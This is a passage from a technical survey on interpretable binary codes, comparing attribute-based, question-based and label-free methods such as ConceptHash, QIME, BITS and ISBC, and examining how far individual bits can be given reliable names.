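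Apart from retrieval, the strongest evidence is the comparison with human labels for bird parts. On three sets of bird photographs, the part positions inferred from ConceptHash's attention maps had normalised errors of 19 to 27 percent, compared with 34 to 38 percent for A²-Net. This supports the claim that the attention maps agree with human labels, but only about where the parts are. Patches exchange information in every layer, so a token that ends up attending only to the head could still carry information about the rest of the picture.

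In the 6-bit codes, similar-looking parts got the same setting of their 2-bit block. The block for heads would be readable if people could describe its four groups and sort new heads into them, but nobody tested this.

Longer codes make this harder. A 64-bit code with four concept tokens has 16-bit blocks, each with 65,536 possible settings. Using eight tokens would shorten the blocks to eight bits, with 256 settings each. But the researchers report that too many tokens cause overfitting and scatter the attention maps around the image, so shorter blocks can stop corresponding to recognisable parts.

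## Codes whose bits are given a meaning in advance

A designer who wants readable bits can choose the attributes first and then train or compute one bit for each. Each bit has a name from the start, but people still have to check that the name predicts when the bit is on.

### Attribute labels for faces and objects

Early work of this kind added attribute labels to codes for image search. In *Two Birds, One Stone* (2015), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a single code to find photographs of the same person and to predict attributes of the face. Two years later, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multifunctional Binary Codes for Both Category and Attribute Oriented Retrieval Tasks*, criticised that method for linking bits to attributes through a simple linear step on hand-picked image features. They trained a whole network instead, with the loss

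$$L = L_{\text{category}} + 0.1\sum_{j} L_j,$$

where $L_{\text{category}}$ is low when a classifier can recover a photograph's category from its code. The term for attribute $j$ is

$$L_j=-\frac{w_j}{w_j+1}\,a_j\log p_j-\frac{1}{w_j+1}\,(1-a_j)\log(1-p_j).$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the photograph has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, $p_j$ is the predicted probability, and $w_j$ is the ratio of training photographs without the attribute to those with it. Without these weights, the network could get a low loss on a rare attribute by always predicting that it is absent.

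This method predicts each attribute from a weighted sum of all the bits instead of giving it its own bit, so information about "metal" can be spread over the whole code without any single bit meaning "metal".

The table gives the mean average precision of 256-bit codes on two sets of photographs. One covers 1,000 kinds of object and has 25 attributes, and the other covers 500 people and has 14. In the attribute search, a result counted as correct only if it matched the query on the chosen attributes (up to three).

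| Trained on | Category search: objects | Category search: faces | Attribute search: objects | Attribute search: faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 35.7 | 27.9 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
| Categories and attributes | 35.3 | 27.4 | 86.8 | 80.4 |

Training with attribute labels barely reduced category search performance. The labels didn't help on objects, because a linear classifier recovered the attributes just as well from a code trained without them. They did help on faces, probably because an attribute such as smiling varies between photographs of the same person.

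Liu and colleagues also built a 256-bit code with named bits. Each of its first 25 bits (14 for faces) stored one predicted attribute, and the rest encoded the category. When the task was to find photographs in the query's category with one attribute changed, the mixed code found more of the right ones than the named code did on both collections. The researchers suspect that the two parts of the named code stored some of the same information.

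### Hand-chosen attributes and random splits

Hand-chosen attributes have sometimes classified photographs worse than random splits did. One possible cause, according to Parikh and Grauman, is that experts may list attributes that a program can't separate using the available image features.

Low prevalence can also be a cause, since rare attributes carry little information. Ten attributes that each apply to 5 percent of the photographs carry at most 2.9 bits in total, but telling 50 equally common animals apart requires at least 5.6 bits. If ten bits each split the 50 animals evenly at random, only about one pair of animals would share a code on average, although a classifier may find such splits harder to learn.

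*Learning Predictable and Discriminative Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2015) instead learns attributes that image features predict reliably and that reflect differences between classes. People have to name these attributes after training. The alternative is to write a very large number of nameable attributes and keep the ones that separate items well, which language models have made practical for text.

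### Answers to written questions

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, made each bit a language model's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the text mentions time. Here is an invented example with two short texts:

- Text A: "The keeper saved a late penalty and United won the cup."
- Text B: "The club will sell its stadium to pay off its debts."

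| Question | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sport? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it give the result of a match? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it mention money? | 0 | 1 |
| Does it mention an individual person? | 1 | 0 |
| Is it about a future event? | 0 | 1 |

The codes are 11010 and 10101, so their Hamming distance is 4. Question-based methods usually compare codes by cosine similarity, which for binary codes is the number of shared 1s divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of 1s in each code. Here the similarity is 1/√(3·3), or 0.33, and it comes from the one shared 1, which means that both texts are about sport.

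If the model takes "penalty" to mean a fine and answers yes to the third question for text A, the cosine similarity rises to 0.58 and the explanation becomes "both are about sport and mention money". It is as easy to read as before, but half of it is false. The first question has a different problem, because people could reasonably disagree about whether text B is about sport or business.

Benara and colleagues used such codes to predict brain activity in three people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and a statistical procedure then removed those that added little. For one listener, the 29 remaining questions predicted brain activity slightly better than an older set of 985 word-based features, with correlations of 0.122 versus 0.118.

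General search needs far more questions. In a small test by the same team, search using 2,000 questions had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.45, where 1 means the right document always came first. BM25, a standard keyword search method, scored 0.77.

### How programs write and select the questions

When a language model sees only sample texts, it tends to write generic questions that most texts answer the same way. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, therefore had the model write questions that separate groups of texts:

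1. Compute an ordinary embedding for each of 6.8 million texts and sort the texts into 5,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, show a language model six texts from it, 18 from the nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions with the answer yes for the first six and no for all the others.
3. Try each question on five more texts from the cluster and five from outside it. Its quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside.
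4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster and remove near-duplicates. This left 9,614 questions.
5. For each question, train a small classifier to predict the language model's answer from a text's embedding.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the second step with whales and dolphins. "Does it live in water?" also fits sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also fits giraffes, but a question about hunting by echolocation separates whales and dolphins from both. They prompt the model to avoid "and" and "or" because in early trials it often just joined two conditions.

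Sun and colleagues estimated that the last step reduces the cost of answering 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million passages from $244,551 with a cheap language model to $41 with the classifiers, including their training.

Two successors change how the questions are chosen. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write questions for medical text and give the language model a list of the medical concepts in each cluster. Removing the list lowered the average retrieval score from 32.2 to 30.9. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) divide large clusters into smaller ones and write questions at each level, so the smaller clusters get more specific questions.

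### How many questions a general code needs

Oda and colleagues' results show how quality depends on the number of questions. Their classifiers take the AnglE embedding as input, so the gap between AnglE's scores and those of the question codes shows how much quality is lost by replacing the embedding with bits whose meanings are set in advance. The similarity score is the correlation between each method's similarity values and people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. All scores are on a 100-point scale.

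| Representation | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE, 1,024 real numbers | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

About 3,000 questions achieve most of the similarity score, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that the score levels off at about that number. Retrieval is still improving at 13,914 questions but remains far below AnglE and also below BM25, which scores 43.2. The AnglE and BM25 scores come from the 2024 paper, so the gap to the best embeddings of late 2026 may be larger.

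The question codes are also long. A code of 9,614 bits takes up about 1,200 bytes, compared with 128 bytes for the signs of AnglE's 1,024 numbers. The codes need so many bits partly because the answer to a specific question is no for most texts. When Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions and counted an answer as yes only if the predicted probability of yes was above 0.7, general questions performed better than specific ones.

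A code with thousands of readable bits is still hard to read as a whole. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pairs of sentences shared an average of 449 yes answers, so fully explaining their similarity would mean reading 449 questions. Oda and colleagues shorten such lists by replacing each specific question with a more general one from the level above. In one example about blood pressure, two general questions replace four specific ones. But the replacement isn't always valid. According to a program that checks whether one statement follows from another, a yes to the specific question implied a yes to the general one in a little over two thirds of cases for many pairs of levels.

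### Wrong answers to clear questions

A bit can be wrong even when its question is clear. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 collections of texts with known answers. The models did fairly well on average, but they were close to chance at judging whether a text was about mathematical research. The texts that weren't came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of those too.

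The classifiers add errors of their own. Sun and colleagues report that theirs matched the language model's answers 96 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of those answers were yes, so a classifier that always answered no would have matched 88 percent. When the classifiers answered yes, the language model agreed 74 percent of the time. Over all questions together, the phi coefficient is about 0.82, which is good for automatic labels. Sun and colleagues did not compare the answers with people's, and Oda and colleagues write that their own questions need a fuller human evaluation.

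A code can do well on a task even if some of its answers are wrong. Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the language model's answers. Its answers differed from the language model's 11.5 percent of the time, but the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111.

In *QIME*, retrieval improved when the bits no longer recorded answers to questions. Tang and colleagues first trained a classifier to answer each question, as Sun and colleagues had. They then tried a version without classifiers, which compares the text's embedding with the embeddings of all 8,855 questions and sets the bits for 256 of the most similar questions to 1, while avoiding near-duplicates. The average retrieval score rose from 32.2 to 41.1, compared with 49.4 for the medical embedding that the method starts from.

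In this version, a 1 means that the question is related to the text, not that the answer is yes. Someone who read the ones as yes answers would often be misled. For example, one note describes a patient with lung cancer whose scan showed that the cancer had spread. The three questions rated highest for this note include one about bacterial infection of the heart, which the note doesn't mention. Every text also gets exactly 256 ones, even if it is only a few words long.

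Descriptions based on sample texts can be even harder to interpret than those based on questions. Tang and colleagues compare their method with LDIR, a 2025 method that describes a text by its similarity to 500 sample texts. For the same patient, one of the three most similar samples was a horoscope for the star sign Cancer.

### Extra information in a named bit

A bit can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers have studied this mainly in concept bottleneck models, which classify an item in two steps. One network predicts named concepts, such as "has wings", and a second predicts the class from those concepts alone. This design is meant to let people see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong.

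The concept predictions are often probabilities, called soft values. For example, the first network might give "is a bird" a probability of 0.91 for gulls and 0.95 for terns. Both values mean "bird", but the second network can use the difference to tell gulls from terns. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes cases where the second network classified items accurately from concepts that should have been uninformative. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes a model harder to interpret and harder to correct through its concepts.

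Accurate concepts can leak too, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The paper measures leakage by predicting the class from only the concepts least correlated with it, then adding the others one at a time. At each step, it compares how well the learned concepts and the true concept labels predict the class. If the learned concepts do better, they must contain information that the labels don't.

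Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.95, so binary codes avoid this form of leakage. Whether they avoid leakage altogether depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c),$$

the information that the soft values $\hat c$ add about the class $y$ once the hard values $c$ are known. By this definition, a code made only of hard values can't leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) instead compares a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ with the true one $C_i$, and counts it as leaking when

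$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

A hard bit can meet this condition through its errors. Suppose that half of all photographs show something with wings, half were taken outdoors, and the two are independent. Suppose also that a "has wings" bit is wrongly on for 20 percent of outdoor photographs without wings, wrongly off for 20 percent of indoor photographs with wings, and otherwise correct. The bit is right 90 percent of the time, but it is on for 60 percent of outdoor photographs and only 40 percent of indoor ones. It therefore carries 0.03 bits of information about the setting, while the true attribute carries none.

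This is very little for one bit. Hard values limit how much each bit can leak, but a long code can still leak a lot. For example, a code could have 25 bits for different attributes, all independent of the setting, with errors of this kind in each bit. If the bits are otherwise independent, a majority vote of them would identify the setting correctly for 85 percent of photographs, while the true attributes would do no better than chance.

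Question-based codes are long, and the classifiers that produce them start from a general-purpose embedding. False yes answers are probably most common for texts whose embeddings are close to those of texts that deserve a yes. Such errors could even help a search. Oda and colleagues got their best results when they counted an answer as yes if the predicted probability of yes was above about 0.3, which includes many answers that the classifier rates as more likely no. They warn that people may disagree with the answers if the threshold is too low. Replacing the classifiers' answers with carefully checked ones and running the same searches again could show how much of the retrieval score depends on such errors.

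## Two label-free codes of 2026, read bit by bit

When a designer writes the questions first, every bit has a name before training starts. Two methods from 2026, BITS and ISBC, instead learn the bits without labels, and the researchers then look at the items to see what the bits might mean. BITS produces 256 bits for a photograph, and ISBC in its standard form produces 16 for a text. Both papers describe the meaning of particular bits, but their evidence differs a lot.

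### A 256-bit message about a photograph

Zaher and colleagues built BITS (Binary Information Transmission for Self-Supervision) to train a general-purpose image network, and the binary code is a by-product. Training uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student:

1. A program makes two altered versions of a photograph by randomly cropping it, changing its colours or blurring it.
2. The teacher computes 256 scores from one version, and a threshold turns them into a 256-bit message.
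3. The student sees only the other version and estimates, for each bit of the message, the probability that it is 1.
4. The loss adds up the student's errors over all 256 bits, and training changes the student to lower it.
5. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's.

If the message were the same for every photograph, the student could always predict it. A second loss term prevents this by spreading the student's scores out:

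$$L_{\text{rate}}=-\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}A\Big).$$

Here $A$ is the covariance matrix of the scores, computed after scaling each photograph's list of scores to length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The determinant is large when the scores vary in many directions and small when some scores repeat others.

Rotating the scores changes neither this term nor ITQ's variance goal, so the term can't favour one set of bits over a rotated set. The prediction loss does depend on the individual bits, because the threshold applies to each score separately. When Zaher and colleagues compared the message as a whole instead of bit by bit, mean average precision for retrieval on ImageNet fell from 43.4 to 36.3.

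A bit with a low prediction loss has to keep its value when the picture is cropped or blurred. That rules out many accidental details, which people would be unlikely to name anyway. But a bit that separates fish, trumpets and churches from everything else can be just as stable under cropping as one that means "contains an animal".

The bits are fairly balanced. Their average entropy is about 0.9, which is the entropy of a bit that is on for 32 or 68 percent of the photographs. Zaher and colleagues also measured the entropy of blocks of eight neighbouring bits and found about 7.1 out of a possible 8. Eight independent bits with an entropy of 0.9 each would give 7.2, so the bits within a block seem close to independent, although both figures are rounded. Bits in different blocks could still carry the same information.

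Retrieval accuracy falls gradually as fewer bits are used. Mean average precision is 47.6 with all 256 bits, 46.0 with 128, 43.7 with 64 and 40.4 with 32, compared with 50.6 for the network's continuous features. The researchers conclude that the information is distributed over the whole message. The gradual decline is compatible with 256 readable bits, since 32 good attributes could separate many classes, but codes from random hyperplanes also lose accuracy gradually as they get shorter.

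### Four bits out of 256

For bit 0, Zaher and colleagues show photographs from two ImageNet classes, tench (a fish) and French horn. In both classes, the photographs with the bit off include people and those with the bit on don't. The researchers interpret the bit as separating objects on their own from objects in a scene with people. The appendix shows only three others of the 256 bits (2, 17 and 121), in three classes each, without naming or describing them.

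The pictures are selected examples. The paper gives no rule for choosing the bits, classes or photographs, and no count of how often bit 0 is off when a person is present. Showing the same contrast in two unrelated classes suggests that the bit isn't tied to one class. But many photographs of tench show an angler holding up the fish, and the angler may be the most obvious difference between photographs in that class. A bit that divides the class for some other reason could easily appear to indicate whether a person is present.

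The training procedure gives another reason for doubt, because if a crop leaves out the angler, the student still has to predict bit 0 from the fish and its surroundings. The bit may therefore record the sort of picture in which people tend to appear. One could check this by computing the phi coefficient between the bit and the presence of a person in a random sample of photographs. This would need no new labelling, since Zaher and colleagues already tested their network on COCO, whose labels mark people.

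It's also unclear whether a "people" bit would appear again. In the best version of BITS, the researchers trained the network for 100 passes through the data and, every ten passes, replaced the part that turns features into bits with a new random one. This raised the retrieval score of the continuous features from 43.4 to 50.6, so the features evidently don't depend on any particular set of bits. The same training run could be used to test whether bits recur, by matching the old bits with the new ones, but the paper reports no such comparison.

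### Sixteen bits for a news story

Iacus and Qi designed Interpretable Sparse Binary Coding (ISBC) for researchers who want to describe and compare texts, so the meaning of the bits matters more in ISBC than in BITS. Their main example is AG News, a collection of 127,600 short news items with four topic labels: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Training does not use the labels.

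A fixed embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, first turns each item into 1,024 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer then computes 16 probabilities from these numbers. During training, each bit is 1 at random with its own probability. After training, it is 1 if the probability is above one half. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from the code as

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{k:\,B_k=1}w_k,$$

which is a constant vector $b$ plus one learned vector $w_k$ for every bit that is on. With the embeddings already computed, training took about 11 minutes on a laptop.

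The loss has five terms:

$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda L_{\text{act}}+L_{\text{bal}}+0.05\,L_{\text{dec}}+0.1\,L_{\text{ent}}.$$

The reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt embeddings, divided by the embeddings' variance. It is the only term that requires the code to preserve information about the text.

The next two terms both aim for six bits out of 16. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of bit $k$ for item $i$, in a batch of $n$ items with $K$ bits, they are

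$$L_{\text{act}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_{ik}-\frac6{16}\Big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{bal}}=\frac1K\sum_k\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_{ik}-\frac6{16}\Big)^2.$$

The codes can be arranged in a table with one row per item and one column per bit. The activity term $L_{\text{act}}$ pushes every row toward about six 1s, and the balance term $L_{\text{bal}}$ pushes every column toward about 37.5 percent 1s. The weight $\lambda$ rises during training if the number of active bits gets too far from six.

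The decorrelation term $L_{\text{dec}}$ penalises the squared covariance between the probabilities of each pair of bits. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, so that few items fall near the threshold.

### Removing one term at a time

Iacus and Qi trained the full version and five versions that each omitted one term, all from three random starts. The table gives averages. The effective number of profiles is the number of equally common profiles that would have the same entropy as the actual ones. Topic accuracy is the balanced accuracy of a probe that predicts the four topics from the bits, so guessing would give 25 percent.

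| Version | Effective number of profiles | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 2,501 | 85.6% |
| Without reconstruction | 47 | 81.0% |
| Without activity | 2,763 | 85.6% |
| Without balance | 1 | 25.0% |
| Without decorrelation | 2,420 | 85.8% |
| Without entropy | 4,480 | 85.0% |

Without the balance term, every item got the same code, with six bits always on and ten always off, which fully satisfies the activity term. So a designer who wants bits for rare attributes would have to replace the balance term in this loss with something else that prevents identical codes.

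Removing the reconstruction term had a surprisingly small effect on topic accuracy, even though the network was no longer trained to preserve the text's content. This is probably because the entropy term pushes boundaries into sparse regions of the embedding space, while the balance term makes each boundary divide the collection. Such boundaries tend to keep groups of similar stories together. However, the bits became much more redundant, with the average absolute correlation between them rising from 0.120 to 0.434.

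Removing the decorrelation term raised that average only from 0.120 to 0.128, a change no larger than its variation between random starts. With bits of this kind, the term adds less than 0.001 to a loss whose reconstruction term is about 0.85. Training also estimates the covariances from batches of only eight stories, far too few to detect a correlation of 0.12. Because the bits were almost equally correlated with and without the term, the experiment can't show whether uncorrelated bits are easier or harder to read.

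### The football bit

To see what a single bit does, Iacus and Qi looked for pairs of profiles that differ in only one bit. They found 224 such pairs with at least 100 stories in each profile, and picked the pair whose smaller profile had the most stories. Because this rule used neither the labels nor the texts, the pair is better evidence than a hand-picked example.

The two profiles differ in bit 8. Both have bits 1, 2, 4, 9, 13 and 14 on and the other nine off.

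| | Bit 8 off | Bit 8 on |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,050 | 1,224 |
| With the label Sports | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Containing "touchdown" or "quarterback" | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Containing "home run" or "inning" | 23.9% | 1.5% |

Almost all of these stories are about sport. Those with the bit on are mostly about American football, and those with it off are about baseball, basketball and other sports. The researchers read 12 random stories from each group, chose the words, and then counted them in both groups.

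The counts work out to about 560 stories that mention touchdowns or quarterbacks when the bit is on and 17 when it is off. So the bit is on for 97 percent of the stories that use either word. The phi coefficient between the bit and the words is 0.51, and the highest possible for groups of these sizes is 0.54. The bit's correlation with American football itself is probably higher than 0.51, since many football stories use neither word.

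But across the whole collection, bit 8 does not mean "about American football", because most items with the bit on are about something else. The supplement links it to World news, and it is on for more than half of the World stories. It is on for at least 43,000 items in total, and the 1,224 stories in the football profile are less than 3 percent of those.

### Why the other bits matter

The four photographs used earlier to compare two codes show how one bit's meaning can depend on another. In code B, the gull is 00, the tern 11, the fire engine 01 and the bus 10. When the first bit is off, the second means "is a vehicle", because it is off for the gull and on for the fire engine. When the first bit is on, the second means "is a bird", because it is off for the bus and on for the tern. Across all four photographs, the second bit has neither meaning, because it is on for one bird and one vehicle.

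Bit 8 seems to work similarly. When it is on, the decoder adds the same vector $w_8$ to the rebuilt embedding, whether the text is a football story or a report from a peace conference. The encoder learns to turn the bit on where adding this vector tends to improve the reconstruction, given the other bits. Among sports stories, that evidently means mainly football, but among World stories it may mean some quite different group. The sixteen vectors have to describe a space with 1,024 dimensions, and the whole code explains only 16 percent of the variance in the embeddings, so each vector probably has to be used for many unrelated groups of stories.

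This uses the 16 bits efficiently. A bit that meant only "American football" would be on for a few percent of the collection and would not distinguish among the rest, and the balance term would penalise it heavily. A bit that also usefully divides the World stories, and separately the business stories, can reach its target of 37.5 percent.

A reader therefore needs several names for each bit, depending on how the other 15 bits are set. Those 15 bits have 32,768 possible settings. Most are rare or never occur, but the 224 pairs with enough stories still average 14 contexts per bit. Iacus and Qi describe only one of the 224 pairs in AG News, so it isn't known how many of the others would show such a clear contrast.

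A bit can also keep its meaning across several contexts. In a separate 16-bit code for tweets about six US airlines, ten pairs of profiles that were large enough to compare differed only in bit 1 or only in bit 14. In all ten, negative tweets were more common with the bit on, by 10 to 35 percentage points. "More likely to be a complaint" is therefore a fair but weak description of these bits in the contexts tested.

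### Names that held up on new texts

Some of the meanings held up on texts not used in training. Iacus and Qi trained another 16-bit code on 111,000 texts from nine sources, including news, tweets, forum posts and scientific abstracts, then applied it to 6,000 new texts from the same sources. For the airline tweets, they held three other bits constant and compared tweets with bit 11 off and on. In the training collection, 71.0 percent were negative with the bit off and 38.5 percent with it on. In the new sample, the figures were 68.1 and 39.7 percent.

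The association is real but too weak to justify giving the bit a name. Labeling every tweet negative when bit 11 is off and not negative when it is on would be correct for 68 percent of tweets with the bit off and 60 percent of tweets with it on.

A complete profile did better: one of the ten most common profiles in the mixed collection belonged largely to sports texts from several sources. In the new sample, 38 texts had this profile, and all were about sport (28 news stories, two posts about hockey and eight tweets). However, most sports stories in the sample must have had other profiles. If topics are equally common in AG News, about 125 of its 500 new items should be about sport, and only 28 had this profile.

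The best test of a single bit comes from PHEME, a collection of 5,802 tweets about five news events. From the tweets about the 2014 hostage siege in a Sydney café, the researchers read 12 with bit 7 on and 12 with it off. Those with the bit on mostly reported on the siege, while the others contained prayers, solidarity and arguments about religion. The researchers made word lists based on this difference and counted the words in 246 held-out tweets. Words such as "hostage", "gunman" and "police" appeared in 76.2 percent of the tweets with the bit on and 14.1 percent of those with it off. The correlation (phi) between the bit and these words was about 0.61 when the other 15 bits were allowed to vary. The encoder was trained on the held-out tweets without labels, but they were not used to make the word lists.

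Even here, the name fits only one event. Bit 7 is also on for most of the tweets about the unrest in Ferguson that got the most or the fewest retweets or favourites, although those tweets aren't about a café siege.

The readings share a weakness because the researchers did them themselves, in some cases with help from a language model. No independent readers proposed names for the bits, and nobody compared the results with random splits. Iacus and Qi acknowledge this and present most of the examples as exploratory.

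### Eleven collections and two ways to score them

Iacus and Qi trained a separate code for each of 11 collections and compared it with the available labels in two ways. The first, adjusted mutual information, measures how closely the groups of texts that share a complete profile match the groups that share a label. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The second is the balanced accuracy of a probe trained to predict the label.

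The first score has a ceiling. A label with few categories can't coincide with thousands of profiles, even if every profile belongs to a single category. If $H_L$ is the entropy of the label and $H_P$ the entropy of the profiles, the score can be at most

$$\frac{2H_L}{H_L+H_P}.$$

The table includes this ceiling. The one for airlines assumes that they are equally common, which makes it slightly too high.

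| Collection and label | Profile agreement | Ceiling | Probe accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets: which airline | 0.51 | 0.57 | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Airline tweets: sentiment | 0.06 | 0.34 | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| PHEME: which event | 0.55 | 0.57 | 98.8% | 20% |
| PHEME: rumour or not | 0.07 | 0.29 | 70.0% | 50% |
| AG News: topic | 0.22 | 0.30 | 85.6% | 25% |
| FakeNewsNet: which source | 0.02 | 0.05 | 89.3% | 50% |
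| FakeNewsNet: true or fake | 0.02 | 0.15 | 65.5% | 50% |

The profiles match airlines and events almost as closely as they could but hardly match sentiment. In the airline collection, the most common profile contains 1,315 tweets. Nearly all of them are about Delta, but 28 percent are negative, 38 percent neutral and 35 percent positive. Agreement is similarly weak in the other collections for labels such as emotion, hate speech and offensive language. The embedding model may be partly responsible, since a code can only keep what the embeddings make prominent.

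FakeNewsNet shows why the two scores need to be considered separately. It combines headlines from two fact-checking collections, with 96 percent coming from one of them. A probe identifies the source quite well, even though profile agreement is only 0.02, against a ceiling of 0.05.

Neither score tests single bits, since profiles can follow the airlines closely even when no bit means any one airline.

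### A bit that covers two events

For PHEME, the supplement gives enough counts to check two bits directly. The table shows how many tweets about each event have bit 5 or bit 11 on.

| Event | Tweets | Bit 5 on | Bit 11 on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo attack | 2,079 | 1,498 | 1,788 | 1,476 |
| Ferguson unrest | 1,143 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Germanwings crash | 469 | 0 | 462 | 0 |
| Ottawa shooting | 890 | 848 | 2 | 0 |
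| Sydney siege | 1,221 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Bit 5 is on for most tweets about either Charlie Hebdo or Ottawa, and bit 11 is on for most tweets about either Charlie Hebdo or Germanwings. Charlie Hebdo is the only event they share, so the two bits together identify it, although neither does alone.

One would expect the balance term to produce unions of events. Each bit in this code is on for 39 to 47 percent of the tweets, and the largest event makes up only 36 percent, so no bit can be on for one event alone.

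Bit 11 has a phi of 0.90 with "about an event in France", the union of the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. This is the closest match in the two papers. It may be a coincidence, because five events form only ten pairs, and people could probably think of something that several of those pairs have in common. A fair test would use tweets about another event in France. If bit 11 stayed off for most of them, it would stand for the two news stories and not for events in France in general.

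### Training again, and changing the embedding model

The names also depend on the training run. The supplement compares the three AG News codes that Iacus and Qi trained with all five loss terms from different random starts. The codes are almost equally good, with topic accuracies varying by about 0.3 points and reconstruction errors by 0.2 percent.

The researchers paired the bits of two codes one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total normalised mutual information. This score is 1 if two bits determine each other and 0 if they are independent. It averaged between 0.163 and 0.173. If each bit is on for 37.5 percent of the stories, that corresponds to a phi coefficient of roughly 0.46. About two thirds of the stories with one bit on would also have its partner on, compared with 37.5 percent by chance.

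This is direct evidence that very different sets of bits can serve the training goal equally well. ISBC learns its bits and decoder together, so it lacks the free rotation of ITQ, but it still learns different bits in each training run. "American football" describes bit 8 in one run. Another run may well separate football from baseball too, but perhaps with a different bit, in a different context, or only through several bits together.

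Changing the length of the code also changes the bits. The researchers looked for chains of three related bits, one each from codes of 8, 16 and 32 bits. The highest-ranked chain had an average phi of 0.40.

Iacus and Qi also trained a 16-bit code on each of five embedding models, which ranged from 23 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They matched the bits for all ten pairs of models, which gave 160 matches. Of these, 109 were positive and 51 were between bits that tend to be on for opposite stories. Grouping the positive matches produced 11 groups of related bits, ten of which included bits from all five models.

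This suggests that the models share some broad divisions of the news. But one-to-one matching always gives every bit a partner, however weak the relation, and the paper doesn't give an average strength for these matches as it does for the random starts. The groups are also broad. In one, 93 percent of the selected stories are about business or technology, and in another, 87 percent are about sport or world news. Telling business from technology takes a combination of bits within the group.

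Two bits had no positive matches. One of them, from Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, is on for 45,023 stories from all four topics. A sample of 30 included a lot of opinion and informal writing, and words such as "maybe" and "really" were unusually common in the stories with the bit on. The bit may encode style, which a comparison with topic labels would not have found. The other bit, from the small model MiniLM, covered sports results, astronauts and a Samsung phone, and the researchers found no single attribute that fits them all.

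Complete profiles agree poorly between models, with adjusted mutual information between 0.17 and 0.38. Some disagreement is inevitable, because two profiles count as different if a single bit differs. Even if each matched pair of bits agreed on 90 percent of stories and disagreed independently of the others, all 16 pairs would agree on only 19 percent of stories.

Two codes trained on the same Qwen embeddings from different random starts scored only about 0.35 or 0.36 against each other. The Qwen code scored slightly higher with the code from NVIDIA's model, at 0.38, but only 0.22 to 0.28 with the codes from the other three models. So a new embedding model usually changed the profiles more than a new random start did, though a new start alone changed them a lot. The adjusted Rand index, which measures whether pairs of stories stay together, was 0.15 to 0.18 between random starts and at most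 0.11 between Qwen and another model.

### ISBC, ITQ and a sparse autoencoder

Iacus and Qi compared their code with other 16-bit codes for the same embeddings, including one from ITQ. HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method, trains a sparse autoencoder, looks for features that predict an outcome, and describes them in words. Here it had 16 features, with six active per story, and the researchers kept only whether each one was active. Explained variance is the share of the embeddings' variation that the best linear decoder can recover from the bits.

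| Code | Bits on, on average | Distinct profiles | Explained variance | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISBC | 5.9 | 12,174 | 16.1% | 85.6% |
| ITQ | 8.0 | 22,805 | 17.2% | 84.8% |
| ITQ, six highest scores only | 6.0 | 6,505 | 15.2% | 82.6% |
| HypotheSAEs, active or not | 6.0 | 7,486 | 14.1% | 75.4% |
| Random hyperplanes | 8.0 | not reported | 6.9% | 54.8% |

ISBC recovers the most variance among the codes with about six active bits. ITQ recovers slightly more with eight and predicts the topic nearly as well. HypotheSAEs loses a lot when its features become bits. With their actual values, it explains 21.6 percent of the variance and reaches 88.0 percent topic accuracy. Its features are meant to be active to different degrees, so this isn't quite a fair test of how well they could be read.

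The comparison covers how much the codes preserve, but nobody read the bits of the other methods, so the football example lacks a control. Stories about the same sport probably lie close together in the embedding space, so many boundaries that cut through the sports stories would leave most of the football on one side. A control would repeat the procedure for ITQ and for random hyperplanes by taking the largest pair of profiles that differ in one bit, reading a dozen stories from each, and counting the words. If those bits gave contrasts as clear as bit 8 does, the embeddings would explain the clarity, not the way ISBC learns its bits.

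## Binary autoencoders for interpreting language models

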